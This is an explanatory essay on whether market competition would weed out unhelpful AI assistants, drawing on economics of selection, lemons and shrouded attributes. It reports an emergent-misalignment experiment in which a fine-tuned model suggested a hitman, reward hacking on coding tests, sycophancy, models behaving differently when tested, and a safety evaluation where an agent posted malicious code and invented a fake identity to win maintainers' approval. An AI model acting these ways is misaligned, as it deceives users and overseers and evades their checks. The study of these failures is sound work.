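# Would market competition eliminate AI systems that turn out to be unhelpful to their users?

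## What it means for an AI system to generalise badly and for a market to remove it

Companies train AI systems such as chatbots and coding assistants on a limited set of examples, then sell them to people who use them for almost anything. Generalisation is how a trained system behaves in situations that differ from those in its training. Systems often generalise well. For example, a model trained on many letters of complaint can write one about a fridge that nobody has complained about before. Sometimes, however, training gives a system a habit that carries over to new situations and does its users no good. A system is unhelpful if its users are no better off than they would have been without it, judged by their own considered aims.

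Whether competition would remove an AI system that generalises badly depends on the habit in question and on what counts as removing it. Competition might quickly eliminate an assistant that cannot add, for example, but never eliminate one that flatters its users. People often argue that bad generalisation hardly matters, because customers will leave a system that fails them and its maker will have to fix it or lose the business. This argument relies on market selection, the process by which products that win more business spread and those that win less become rarer or disappear.

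### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that produces text, and its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which are set by training rather than by hand. In the first phase, pre-training, the developers feed the model the opening of a document, such as a news article or a piece of code, and a procedure adjusts the parameters so that the model better predicts what comes next. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the amount of text for one current model at more than 10 trillion tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Prediction at this scale takes competence. For example, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that a model needs some method of long multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28.

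After pre-training, a model will continue any document, including a rude or false one. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers give it dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjust its parameters to make the answers they prefer more likely. Some of this training uses preference data, in which people rate answers or choose the better of two answers to the same request. A second model learns to predict these judgments and can then grade far more answers than people could. Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, states in its documentation for Claude Opus 5 that it pays workers to make such choices, and that its post-training aims at the values in a written "constitution". Developers also use task rewards. They set a problem whose answer a program can check, such as code that must pass a test, and reinforce whatever led to a pass, which has at times included tricks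 for passing the test without solving the problem.

Both signals are stand-ins for what the developers want. A rater's choice records perceived value, which is what the person believes an answer is worth, rather than benefit, which is what the answer does for that person whether or not they notice. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay published in The Gradient in the early years of chatbots, complained that such methods address how to build a chatbot that "sounds good" instead of how to build a good one. It also described preference training as "almost exactly tailored to build better products" and compared it to a focus group. This matters for competition because if a firm already trains its model on what people like, customers' likes shape the product before any customer can leave, and any gap between liking and benefit is present from the start.

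Developers can't simply choose how a model will behave in new situations, because the training examples don't determine it. Many different settings of the parameters would give the same good answers on the examples and different answers elsewhere. Suppose developers reward a model for accurate and kindly answers to medical questions. The model may learn a general tendency towards accuracy, or a tendency to reassure people. If the reassuring answer was also the accurate one throughout training, both tendencies would earn the same scores. Training produces one setting, and the developers find out which by testing the model afterwards. Those tests cover more situations than training did, but they don't cover everything users will ask.

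There is also some reason to expect faults of character to last longer than faults of competence. A model with a bad habit in arithmetic will keep producing sums that do not agree and programs that crash, and a capable model can often trace the error and work around it. A habit of reassuring people causes no crash, so it persists until somebody looks for it or customers object.

### The insecure-code experiment

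The best-known demonstration that narrow training can have broad effects dates from February 2025, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, by training the finished model further on a small, specialised data set of 6,000 coding requests. Each came with a reply that consisted of code with a security hole and no warning. In one reply, the code copies a file, as the user asked, and then gives everyone with access to the machine permission to alter the file.

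As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. Its behaviour also changed unexpectedly on questions unrelated to code. The researchers asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and another model graded the answers for harm. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, meaning at odds with what developers and users want from an assistant, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, the model suggested a hitman. With the later GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50%. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

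Three comparisons help to narrow down the cause. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned one set of models on secure code, another to comply with harmful requests, and a third on the same insecure code but with the user explicitly asking for it, for example for teaching. None of them showed similar behaviour. Because only the request had changed in the third comparison, Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the code matters as well as the code itself. Marks and colleagues suggest an explanation. A model learns in pre-training to imitate many sorts of character, and on their view training it on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. A character who adds security flaws to a stranger's program without being asked would probably behave badly in other ways too.

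Many groups have since reproduced the result, with training data ranging from bad medical advice to reckless tips on extreme sports, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that the measured rate shifts with the choice of questions, grading model and cut-off score, and that the explanation remains in dispute. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the effect as brittle and reports that a finding about how quickly good examples could undo the damage depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, could not reliably produce the effect with human-written web documents about villains and domination, though artificial question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did produce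 it. None of this shows that developers can predict a model's behaviour from its training data. If anything, an effect that depends on response length is harder to predict than a robust one.

Training for good behaviour can generalise in the same way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, added a small amount of training for traits such as honesty and openness to correction to an otherwise ordinary post-training run at OpenAI. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations than a comparison model trained with the same computing power. Training for good conduct in health conversations alone also improved results on tests of deception and of cheating at tasks. A firm that rewards good behaviour in training may therefore get more of it than it trained for, and the same may be true of bad behaviour. The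 outcome then depends heavily on which behaviour customers give the firm a reason to reward.

The insecure-code model was made for research, and a commercial AI system that recommended hitmen would be withdrawn within a week. The bad behaviours that matter commercially are mostly less dramatic, so in this respect the model is a poor guide to them.

### Four ways of being unhelpful

Some systems are useless at once. An assistant invents the time of a train, and the user finds an empty platform the same afternoon.

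Others are useful now but harmful later. For example, the file-copying code from the experiment works, and the user moves on to the next job. The harm comes when an intruder alters the file, perhaps years later, and it may fall on someone other than the user.

A system can also be pleasing but unhelpful. For example, an assistant might praise a user's plan for a café, but the praise doesn't help the café cover its rent. This user keeps coming back because of the assistant's appeal, which is the part of perceived value that does not come from benefit. Appeal includes flattery, habit and enjoyment of the conversation. Its most familiar form is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users more than the facts warrant.

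Finally, a system can be demoralising and leave users less confident, less able or less willing to act for themselves. For example, someone who has an assistant draft every awkward email may, after a year, be unwilling to send one without it, even if every draft was good. This case is commercially unusual because the harm can raise demand, since the subscription seems more valuable to users who feel less able.

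A single product may do all of these things to different people, or to the same person in different weeks, but they give customers very different grounds for leaving. The traveller on the platform has a grievance and knows whom to blame, while the owner of the altered file may never connect theirs with the assistant. The café owner and the email writer may have no complaint.

### Four things "eliminate" can mean

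Competition could eliminate the assistant that praises bad business plans in four ways. In the mildest, the firm retrains the model to stop flattering users, and the product continues under the same name with the same customers. In the second, the firm withdraws the product. This removes the flattery only if the successor lacks it, and a successor trained on the same preference data may well flatter users too. In the third, the product loses market share, which reduces the total harm, but the remaining users get the same flattery as before. In the fourth, the firm fails. Even this may not end the flattery, because rivals may flatter just as much, and if the firm had published the model's parameters, as many developers do, anyone with a copy can keep running it.

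What users have at stake is the behaviour. Withdrawals, lost share and bankruptcies matter to them so far as they make the behaviour rarer in the systems people actually use, and it is easy to cite a failed firm as proof that competition works without checking whether they did. The cause matters as well. If engineers catch a fault in testing before release, or a regulator orders a change, the behaviour goes away, but customers did not drive it out by leaving. (Fear of their leaving may have been why the engineers ran the test, and that is a fair point for the defender of competition to make.)

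### What any process of selection requires

Market selection works like natural selection and needs the same conditions. Products must vary in the trait, firms must base later products on the successful ones, and success must depend on the trait. If any of these conditions is missing, even fierce competition won't change the trait.

AI assistants may not differ enough for competition to remove the bad ones. If every firm trains its assistant on the choices of similar raters, the assistants may all flatter to a similar degree, and a customer who switches gains nothing. Models do differ to some extent. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on thirteen data sets and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. But models from different firms can also share a fault. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in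 models from both OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba.

AI firms often copy their rivals' systems and their own earlier ones, sometimes by training a new model on the output of older models. OpenAI, for example, lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated artificial training data for GPT-6 Astra. But a firm that imitates a popular rival, or its own last success, seldom knows exactly which features attracted customers, so it may copy the faults along with the strengths.

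Most of the disagreement is about how much success depends on the trait. Suppose two assistants start with equal numbers of users and gain no new ones. The better one keeps 95% of its users each month, while the other has a bad habit that annoys people and keeps 90%. After a year, the better assistant has about 54% of its original users and the worse one about 28%, so the worse one's share of the remaining users has fallen from a half to roughly a third. Selection has reduced its share but is still some way from eliminating it. If users don't notice the habit, both assistants keep 95% and their shares stay equal, however much damage the habit does. If users enjoy the habit and the assistant that has it keeps 97%, its share grows, so selection spreads the fault.

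### What buyers can find out, and when

Whether users notice a fault depends a good deal on the kind of thing they are buying. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that a buyer can determine by inspection before the purchase, such as the style of a dress, from qualities that a buyer learns only afterwards, such as the taste of tinned tuna. Goods of the first kind are called search goods and goods of the second kind experience goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck and co-authors) gives clothes and wine as examples. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge reliably even after using them. The usual example is car repair, where the owner can see that the car runs but cannot tell whether it needed the new part.

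AI systems fall into all three classes. A synthetic voice for an audiobook is close to a search good, since the publisher can listen to samples before paying for it. Automatic transcription is an experience good, because someone who attended the meeting can tell whether the transcript is right by reading it. Advice on whether to accept a legal settlement is a credence good. A client who settles never learns what the court would have awarded, and a client who rejects advice to settle and then loses cannot tell whether the advice was sound or the loss was bad luck.

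The classes were made for goods such as tins and dresses, and they fit a general-purpose assistant awkwardly because one subscription covers all these uses. A customer who stays for the easily checked transcripts also receives legal advice that is hard to check. A single answer can also be easy to check in one respect and hard in another. The user of the file-copying code can see within a second that it copied the file, but without a security expert may never find out that it left the file open to strangers.

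## The case that competition removes unhelpful AI systems

Market competition can select better products even when neither buyers nor sellers know what makes them better. Economists developed this idea and debated its limits decades before commercial chatbots existed. The claim that competition will remove unhelpful AI systems is based on this idea and has some of the same gaps.

### Firms that survive without knowing why

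Textbook economics assumes that a firm chooses whatever will earn it the most profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that a firm cannot do this if it cannot foresee the future. Each course of action has a range of possible results, and these ranges overlap, so no rule can identify in advance which one will earn the most. Alchian argued that economists could still predict which kinds of firm would survive, because a firm's survival depends on making a profit, whatever its reasons for acting as it did.

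Alchian imagined thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, and before long the only travellers still moving are on that road. They were lucky, though they may look wise. In his second example, wages rise, and every employer tells a researcher that his workforce is the same size as before. Firms that already used little labour relative to their capital now have lower costs than the rest and are more likely to survive. The average firm ends up using less labour, even though no firm decided to.

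On this account, survival requires only a profit, which goes to whoever does better than their actual competitors. Alchian compared this to a race that the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. He also warned against inferring merit from long survival. If two million Parisians paired off to toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stopped when its players were level again, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. By the same reasoning, an AI assistant that has outlasted its rivals may be better than they were, or it may have survived by luck among many competitors.

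Milton Friedman drew the stronger conclusion, in a 1953 essay on method, that economists could treat firms as if they maximised profit. Critics had objected that real businesspeople do not make the calculations found in textbooks. Friedman replied that expert billiard players do not work out the geometry of their shots either, but they play as if they did, or they would not be experts. A firm might act from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot", but he argued that it would prosper and expand if it happened to do what a profit-maximiser would do, and lose resources if it did not. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), a review of this literature, describes Friedman's version as the extreme one and Alchian's as much milder, because Alchian expected the survivors to be better than their rivals but not necessarily the best possible.

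In both economists' accounts, the market rewards profit. Neither was asking whether products help their buyers, and inferring that profitable products are helpful requires further premises.

### Winter's objection and the replies to it

Selection can choose only among what somebody has tried. Alchian accepted this, and Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, apply it to Friedman's argument, pointing out that the market cannot select a firm that maximises profit if no firm does. The economist Sidney Winter made the fullest case against Friedman in a dissertation finished in 1964, though Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, noted that it remained less well known than the essay it criticised. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalled that in his models, Friedman's conclusion depended on several key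 assumptions "not mentioned by Friedman".

Tokumaru sets out those assumptions in *Innovation and Organization*. Firms must follow fairly stable rules, because selection cannot act on a firm's rules if its behavior changes every year. Good and bad rules must also lead to different actions under the conditions firms face. A firm with a poor rule can survive indefinitely if the rule produces the right action in present conditions, and it will fail only if conditions change and stay changed for long enough. Finally, a poor type of firm can remain common, however many fail, if enough new ones of the same type keep entering.

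The second assumption matters a good deal for AI. As long as most users of a medical assistant ask about harmless symptoms, a model that has learned to reassure people will do as well as an accurate one, and the market will provide no more evidence of the difference than training did.

Winter later added, as Tokumaru also reports, that market success depends on a firm's overall performance, so a very good solution in one area can make up for blunders in others. Similarly, an AI assistant that produces accurate transcripts could succeed despite giving poor legal advice.

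Competition needs a variety of AI systems to select from, and developers are well placed to supply it because they can train several versions of an assistant from one pre-trained model and compare them. Alchian thought that firms imperfectly copy whatever seems to have worked for others, and that some of their mistakes turn out to be improvements. Other firms innovate on purpose. Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that where firms compete actively, instead of each holding its own small monopoly, only those that have come close to the best position will last.

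The other reply is that the argument for AI markets requires much less than Friedman's did. Friedman's argument required surviving firms to behave like ideal profit-maximisers. Competition can remove an assistant that invents train times if just one rival invents fewer and customers prefer that rival. Winter's objection is therefore stronger against Friedman's argument than against the one about AI, though it still applies where every assistant on offer has the same fault.

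Friedman's idea also has some mathematical support. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) modelled an economy in which firms can invest only what they have earned. If two firms have equally patient owners, a profit-maximising firm that consistently earns a higher return on its investment drives the other out. But prices shift as firms grow, so the economy may never stabilise, and consumers may be worse served than they could be even if every surviving firm maximises profit.

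The result weakens further once firms can raise money from investors. In some of Blume and Easley's examples, investors with mistaken expectations grow richer and keep funding firms that do not maximise profit. Friedman had already granted that outside resources could keep an unsuccessful business alive. This exception is large in AI, where investors have funded several developers through years of losses. Such a developer can lose customers for a long time before it has to close, although its investors will probably ask why the customers are leaving.

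### The argument applied to AI

Winter (1987), in *Competition and Selection*, called the survival argument an informal "crutch" for standard economic theory, something that economists lean on without examining it much. It often does the same job in conversations about AI. Written out, the AI version has four premises:

1. Users want help.
2. Users notice when they are not getting it.
3. Users who notice can leave for something better.
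4. Developers lose money when users leave, and so they mend the product or give it up.

If all four hold for some bad habit, the habit should become rare. Each premise has a good deal going for it.

It is nearly obvious that customers in much of the market want AI systems that help them. A company that pays for a coding assistant wants programs that run, and a publisher that pays for transcription wants accurate transcripts. Many people who chat with an assistant for companionship also want correct answers to practical questions, such as bus times.

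The second premise can hold even if some users are poor judges. A few demanding customers may find a fault and tell the rest, and reviewers and testing firms do this professionally. Users as a group also try a product on far more kinds of work than its developer could. In a slide talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan points to a big gap between models and products, and warns that tests of a model do not show whether products built on it are useful. If that is right, customers learn things from daily use that the developer's tests would miss.

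Individuals can often switch assistants easily. Somebody who doubts an answer can put the same question to a rival assistant in a minute or two, and a monthly subscription commits the customer for a month at most. Switching takes more work for businesses that have built an assistant into their own software, but they can test several suppliers on the same tasks before they choose.

Developers lose subscription and usage fees when customers leave. If the prospect of losing this income prompts developers to test for faults before release, competition may have a large effect even when very few customers switch.

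The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present a version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as something like a separate species. If AI is a technology of that kind, ordinary business pressures apply to it. They argue that poorly controlled AI is too error-prone to make business sense.

Narayanan illustrates the point with the history of cars. For several decades, people thought safety was entirely the driver's responsibility. Once they began to hold manufacturers responsible, building cars with very poor safety engineering stopped making business sense. Commercial pressure did improve cars, but it was weak for decades in a market full of paying customers, and it grew when people changed their minds about who should be held responsible for crashes. The fourth premise therefore came true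 for cars partly because of changes outside the market.

*Incentives and Selection*, an online essay, makes a related argument about AI systems that might act for their own ends. It argues that writers on AI threats often show that a system could do something terrible without showing that the system would benefit or that training favours systems of that sort. For example, an AI that brought down civilisation would lose the economy from which it could buy nearly everything it wanted. Some readers replied that an AI might accept that loss to be rid of rivals. Because the argument is about what benefits the AI, it does not show that customers would drive out a bad product. The essay's demand for evidence of selection is fair, but it applies equally to people who expect the market to select for helpfulness.

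### Alignment taxes and alignment windfalls

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. Many people in the field worry that competition works against it, because careful training and testing take time and money and may leave a model less capable. They call this burden the alignment tax, and they fear that firms that take it on will lose to competitors that don't.

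Optimists answer that customers pay for some of these constraints. Few businesses have a use for a model that has only been pre-trained. Post-training rules out most of the text that the model could produce, and a much larger share of what remains is useful. Buyers have been happy to accept a narrower range of outputs in exchange for reliability. This is more obvious for machines that act in the physical world, since a warehouse robot that breaks more goods than it packs has no commercial value, however intelligent it is.

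On this view, safety work does not have to reduce all of a system's capabilities together. Developers can limit some abilities without affecting the ones that sell, and some of the abilities in disaster scenarios have no buyers at all. Nobody today would pay extra for an assistant that plans billions of years ahead, so a developer loses almost nothing by leaving that out. But longer planning is worth paying for at every step from minutes to years. Customers might reward each small extension, and developers could not tell from demand when the next one would become dangerous.

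Some optimists add that a few large and fairly cautious companies dominate AI, and that these companies can absorb a small alignment tax without being overtaken. That may be true, but it conflicts with the rest of the case, because if competition is too weak to hurt a careful firm, it may also be too weak to hurt an unhelpful one.

An alignment windfall is the opposite of an alignment tax. One definition counts any investment that a company expects both to help align very powerful future AI and to improve its own finances within 3 to 12 months. Tools that let engineers see inside a model are a possible example, because they help find faults and customers will pay for them. Another is a research assistant for scientists that breaks a question into steps the user can check. Scientists stake their reputations on its answers, so the company can sell it only if it is accurate. Success can also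 lead to further success, because companies that sell reliable AI attract more investment and hire and train people who know how to make AI reliable.

This argument is better than the claim that bad products fail, because it explains how firms would come to make good ones. How widely it applies depends on how many windfalls there are and whether firms find them. A start-up tends to plan a month or two ahead and improve whatever already sells, so it may miss a windfall that takes a year to pay off. A firm that does find one has a strong reason to keep it secret, which slows the copying that selection depends on. Some safety work is also simply a disadvantage to the firm that does it. For instance, making a model behave predictably when someone tries to trick it can make it slightly worse at everyday tasks.

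The example optimists cite most readily is preference training, which turned an unsaleable model into a popular product. It is also the most awkward example for them, because sales would be the same whether customers liked the answers for their help or for their flattery.

### A worked example

Suppose two assistants start with 10,000 users each and gain no new ones. The better assistant keeps 95% of its users each month. The worse one often gives wrong answers and keeps 80%. After n months, the worse assistant's share of all remaining users is

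1 / (1 + (0.95 / 0.80)ⁿ).

After 12 months the better assistant has about 5,400 users and the worse one has about 690, or 11% of the total. After 24 months the figures are about 2,920 and 47, and the worse assistant's share is under 2%. The ratio of the worse assistant's users to the better one's halves roughly every four months. Market selection produces this decline without any action by regulators or safety researchers.

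The worse assistant loses share quickly because it keeps only 80% of its users each month, while the better one keeps 95%. If it kept 90%, its share would take about six years to fall to 2%. The 15-point gap reflects the combined effect of the first three premises: users want right answers, realise when they are getting wrong ones, and have somewhere else to go. If only a fifth of the people who would leave over wrong answers ever found out about them, the worse assistant would lose an extra 3% of its users each month instead of an extra 15%, and would keep 92%.

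The assumption that no new users arrive matters just as much, since real products advertise. Suppose instead that each assistant gains 500 users a month. The better one then stays at 10,000, because it gains as many as it loses. The worse one shrinks towards 2,500, where its gains and losses also balance, and it keeps a fifth of the market for as long as new users keep arriving. It would disappear only if its former users warned new ones away.

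| Assumption | Worse assistant's share after 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps 80% a month, with no new users | 11% | 2% |
| Only a fifth of those who would leave find out, so it keeps 92% | 40% | 32% |
| It keeps 80%, but each assistant gains 500 users a month | 23% | 20% |

Whether competitors start out equal also matters. An assistant preinstalled on phones may begin with ten times as many users as a better rival. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* reports on models of competing organisations in which weaker strategies often survived if they had become common enough early on.

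A steady 80% monthly retention rate also assumes that the remaining users are as ready to leave as those who have gone. More likely, the people who mind wrong answers most leave first, and the rest are less inclined to leave. However, the example is unfair to the case for competition in assuming that the developer does nothing for two years while losing a fifth of its users every month. Most companies would retrain the model long before that.

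The example doesn't include money, so it leaves out the fourth premise. If the 10,000 users each pay $20 a month, a fall to 690 users cuts monthly income from $200,000 to under $14,000, and the developer will notice. But if they use a free version that costs more to run than it earns in advertising, each departure saves the developer a little money.

### Which kinds of unhelpfulness the argument covers

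The argument is strongest for systems whose failures users notice quickly. The traveller who relied on an invented train time wanted the right one, learned the same afternoon that it was wrong, and can easily try another assistant. If the traveller was paying and switches, the developer loses a subscription. All four premises are easily met in this case, so competition would probably eliminate most systems with faults of this kind.

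The case is weaker for AI systems that help now and do harm later. An assistant that leaves a file open to strangers can keep its customers for years before an intruder finds the file. By then the developer may have replaced the model several times, so a customer who leaves is punishing a different product. Competition works better when the buyer is a company that employs people to check code for security holes, because they may find the fault within days of the purchase.

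The first two premises are already doubtful in the case of the café owner whose assistant praised a bad plan. The owner wanted a café that would pay its rent, but also enjoyed the praise and had no reason to suspect it. A defender of competition can reply that a rival could win customers from flattering assistants by advertising a frank one. Some buyers would certainly want one. For example, a bank that uses AI to read business plans has no use for compliments to the applicant.

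The hardest case for this argument is a user who can no longer face writing an awkward email without an assistant. Switching to a rival is easy, but the rival would also draft the emails, so the switch would not make the user more confident. For competition to help, a company would have to sell a product that teaches people to write their own emails, and users would have to choose it over one that writes the emails for them.

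## The case that competition keeps whatever pleases users, helpful or not

On the pessimistic view, competition normally produces cases like those of the café owner and the email writer. Customers stay with an assistant for the value they perceive, so competition favours benefits only as far as customers can see them, and it favours appeal whether or not the assistant helps. The less helpful assistant can win even when developers aren't greedy and everyone in the market acts sensibly on what they know.

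### When the less helpful product wins

Let the perceived value of an assistant be

V = qB + A,

where B is its benefit, q is the share of that benefit the user can see (from 0 to 1) and A is its appeal. Users choose the assistant with the higher V.

Suppose a frank assistant has B = 10 and A = 1, and a flattering one has B = 4 and A = 5. Users value the frank one at 10q + 1 and the flattering one at 4q + 5. They choose the flattering one if 4q + 5 > 10q + 1, or q < 2/3. For example, a user who can see half the benefit (q = 1/2) values the frank assistant at 6 and the flattering one at 7. By choosing the flattering one, this user gives up six units of benefit, only three of which were visible.

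The threshold is the gap in appeal divided by the gap in benefit, which here is 4/6. A product that does net harm can still win if users see little enough of its effects. For example, an assistant with B = −2 and A = 5 beats the frank one whenever q is below 1/3.

| Share of benefit the user can see (q) | Frank assistant (B = 10, A = 1) | Flattering assistant (B = 4, A = 5) | Harmful assistant (B = −2, A = 5) |
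|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 6.2 | 4.4 |

The same formula applies to what developers build. An extra unit of benefit raises perceived value by q, while an extra unit of appeal raises it by 1. If q is 0.5, a developer with a month of engineering time will win more customers by working on appeal, unless the month would produce more than twice as much benefit as appeal. Fiercer competition adds to the pressure, because a firm that is losing customers probably can't spend time on benefits its users will never notice, as a secure monopoly could.

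These numbers are invented and show only what would have to be true for the pessimists to be right. The value of q varies by user and task, and experiments would have to measure how much users notice. Benefit and appeal can also rise together, since a clear and friendly explanation is both pleasant to read and easier to use. If the gap in appeal is larger than the gap in benefit, the less helpful product wins even among users who notice everything. A defender of competition could reasonably say that some of those users just want to enjoy themselves, but the pessimist will point to cigarettes, whose buyers often know the harm and wish they could stop.

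### Why better quality may earn nothing

If buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, a seller has little reason to offer good ones. Akerlof (1970) worked this out for used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"*. The owner of a used car knows how good it is, while a buyer knows only how good used cars are on average. Good cars and bad ones ("lemons") therefore sell for the same price. That price is too low for the owners of the best cars, so they keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars keep theirs too.

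In Akerlof's example, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Each owner values a car at its quality, and each buyer would value the same car at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price of 1, only the owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who refuses to pay 1 for it. At any price p, the average car on offer is worth only 0.75p to buyers, so no cars are sold.

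Akerlof argued that when buyers judge by an average, the return on good quality goes mainly to the whole group of sellers rather than to the seller who provides it. Suppose people think of "medical advice from AI" as one thing, and ten developers have equal shares of the market. A developer that pays for more accurate advice bears the whole cost and gets about a tenth of the improvement in reputation.

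The market for AI assistants differs from Akerlof's used-car market in two ways. Akerlof's buyers know that the average car is poor and stay away, whereas the café owner suspects nothing and keeps paying. Akerlof's sellers know exactly what they are selling, but AI developers often don't. The lemons model therefore explains why developers might neglect quality that nobody can see, but not why users would return to a flatterer. As a remedy, Akerlof described merchants who can profit from recognising good cars and guaranteeing them. A trusted brand or testing firm could do the same for AI, though he warned that such institutions tend to concentrate power.

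### Why a rival may not expose a hidden fault

A developer with a better assistant could tell the public what is wrong with the others. The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that competitive firms have an incentive to do this, because they can win over the customers they inform. But Gabaix and Laibson showed in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006) that a firm may gain nothing from informing customers, even if advertising is free.

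In Gabaix and Laibson's example, a hotel room costs $100 to supply. Hilton advertises it for $80 and makes up the difference by charging each guest $20 for extras such as parking and telephone calls, which cost the hotel nothing. Guests don't think about extras when they book. A rival called Transparent charges $100 for the room, makes the extras free and warns the public about Hilton. Guests who understand the warning do better to book Hilton's $80 room and avoid the extras, for instance by bringing a mobile phone, at a cost of perhaps $10 in inconvenience. This costs them $90 in all, less than Transparent's $100. Hilton loses money on them, and Transparent gets no new guests. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

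Hiding the charges is stable only if enough guests remain unaware of them. If a share s of guests are unaware, the extras bring in an average of $20 × s per guest, and competition forces hotels to cut the room price by that amount. An informed guest does better at Hilton if this discount exceeds the $10 inconvenience of avoiding the extras, which requires s to be above one half. Below that level, hotels can do as well by advertising the price of their extras, which they cut to $10. More generally, the threshold is the cost of avoiding the extras divided by their price.

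Real markets can be well above such a threshold. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine, even though ink would cost ten times as much as the printer over the printer's life. Customers do learn. Bank customers, for example, pay fewer of these fees the longer they hold an account. But new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and firms invent new charges.

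The model is about prices, so applying it to AI behaviour takes an extra step. Suppose a free assistant earns its money from ads, and users who enjoy its flattery stay longer and see more ads. A rival that sells a frank assistant by subscription pays for a campaign warning people about the flattery. Some of the people who see the campaign learn to add "be critical" to their requests and keep using the free assistant, so the rival gains nothing from having helped them.

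This step in the argument fails in some cases. Gabaix and Laibson found that firms go on hiding a cost only if informed customers can avoid it fairly easily. A user who can't tell flattery from deserved praise, even after a warning, can't easily avoid the flattery and so has a reason to switch to a frank assistant. For the hiding to last, the unaware users must also be the profitable ones. With a flat monthly fee, someone who spends hours each day being flattered costs the developer more than someone who asks two questions a week.

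### "You get what you measure"

The economic arguments above would apply to any product. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on people's ratings, argued that machine learning makes the problem worse. He began from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because that depends on the kind of society he wants and whether Alice would help create it.

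Many goals come in pairs like this. It is easier to measure whether people feel less uncertain than whether they know more, and easier to measure whether they report being satisfied than whether they live well. Machine learning can try vastly more strategies than people can, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between how well organisations achieve the easily measured goals and how well they achieve the others. In the formula, a developer can measure perceived value within a week, but the part of the benefit that users can't see doesn't show up in the results. A developer that tests ten thousand versions of an assistant will probably find more ways to raise appeal than one that tests ten.

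Christiano expected people to notice such problems and correct the measures for a while, until the systems became too complicated to correct. He predicted that companies would eventually make their profits mostly through consumer manipulation, regulatory capture, extortion and theft. The post gives reasons for this prediction but no data or timeline.

In the comments, readers disputed how far the process would go. Carl Shulman replied that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to improve alignment further and to undo things like the manipulation of Facebook users for clicks. Another commenter thought that people would catch and patch a misbehaving system many times before it found a harm they didn't notice. This is reassuring because it suggests the process would be slow, but the patching would also select for hidden faults, since each round of complaints removes the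 faults that people notice and leaves the others in place.

In reply to a later critique, *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*, Christiano said his argument did not assume that competition would increase. Organisations that pursue easily measured goals, he said, already tend to beat those that don't.

In November 2026 Christiano opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto with a much more urgent warning. He saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him putting the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be in control and that people who wanted to stop them would be powerless.

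Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Hinton described training on human ratings as a temporary band-aid, because it gives a system an incentive to get a high score rather than to help. This diagnosis applies to a bad café plan as well as to a takeover. Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent based on Claude posted malicious code on a public site to complete its task. When the human maintainers got in its way, it sought their approval by creating a second identity that posed as a user of the software and vouched for the request.

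Christiano also said that AI systems can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants, according to Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. This weakens the argument that competition helps because businesses can compare several suppliers before choosing one. The comparison is less useful if the systems behave better during the trial than afterwards.

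### The Moloch's Bargain experiment

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it less honest. "Moloch" is a nickname for competition in which everyone sacrifices something they value to keep up. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles.

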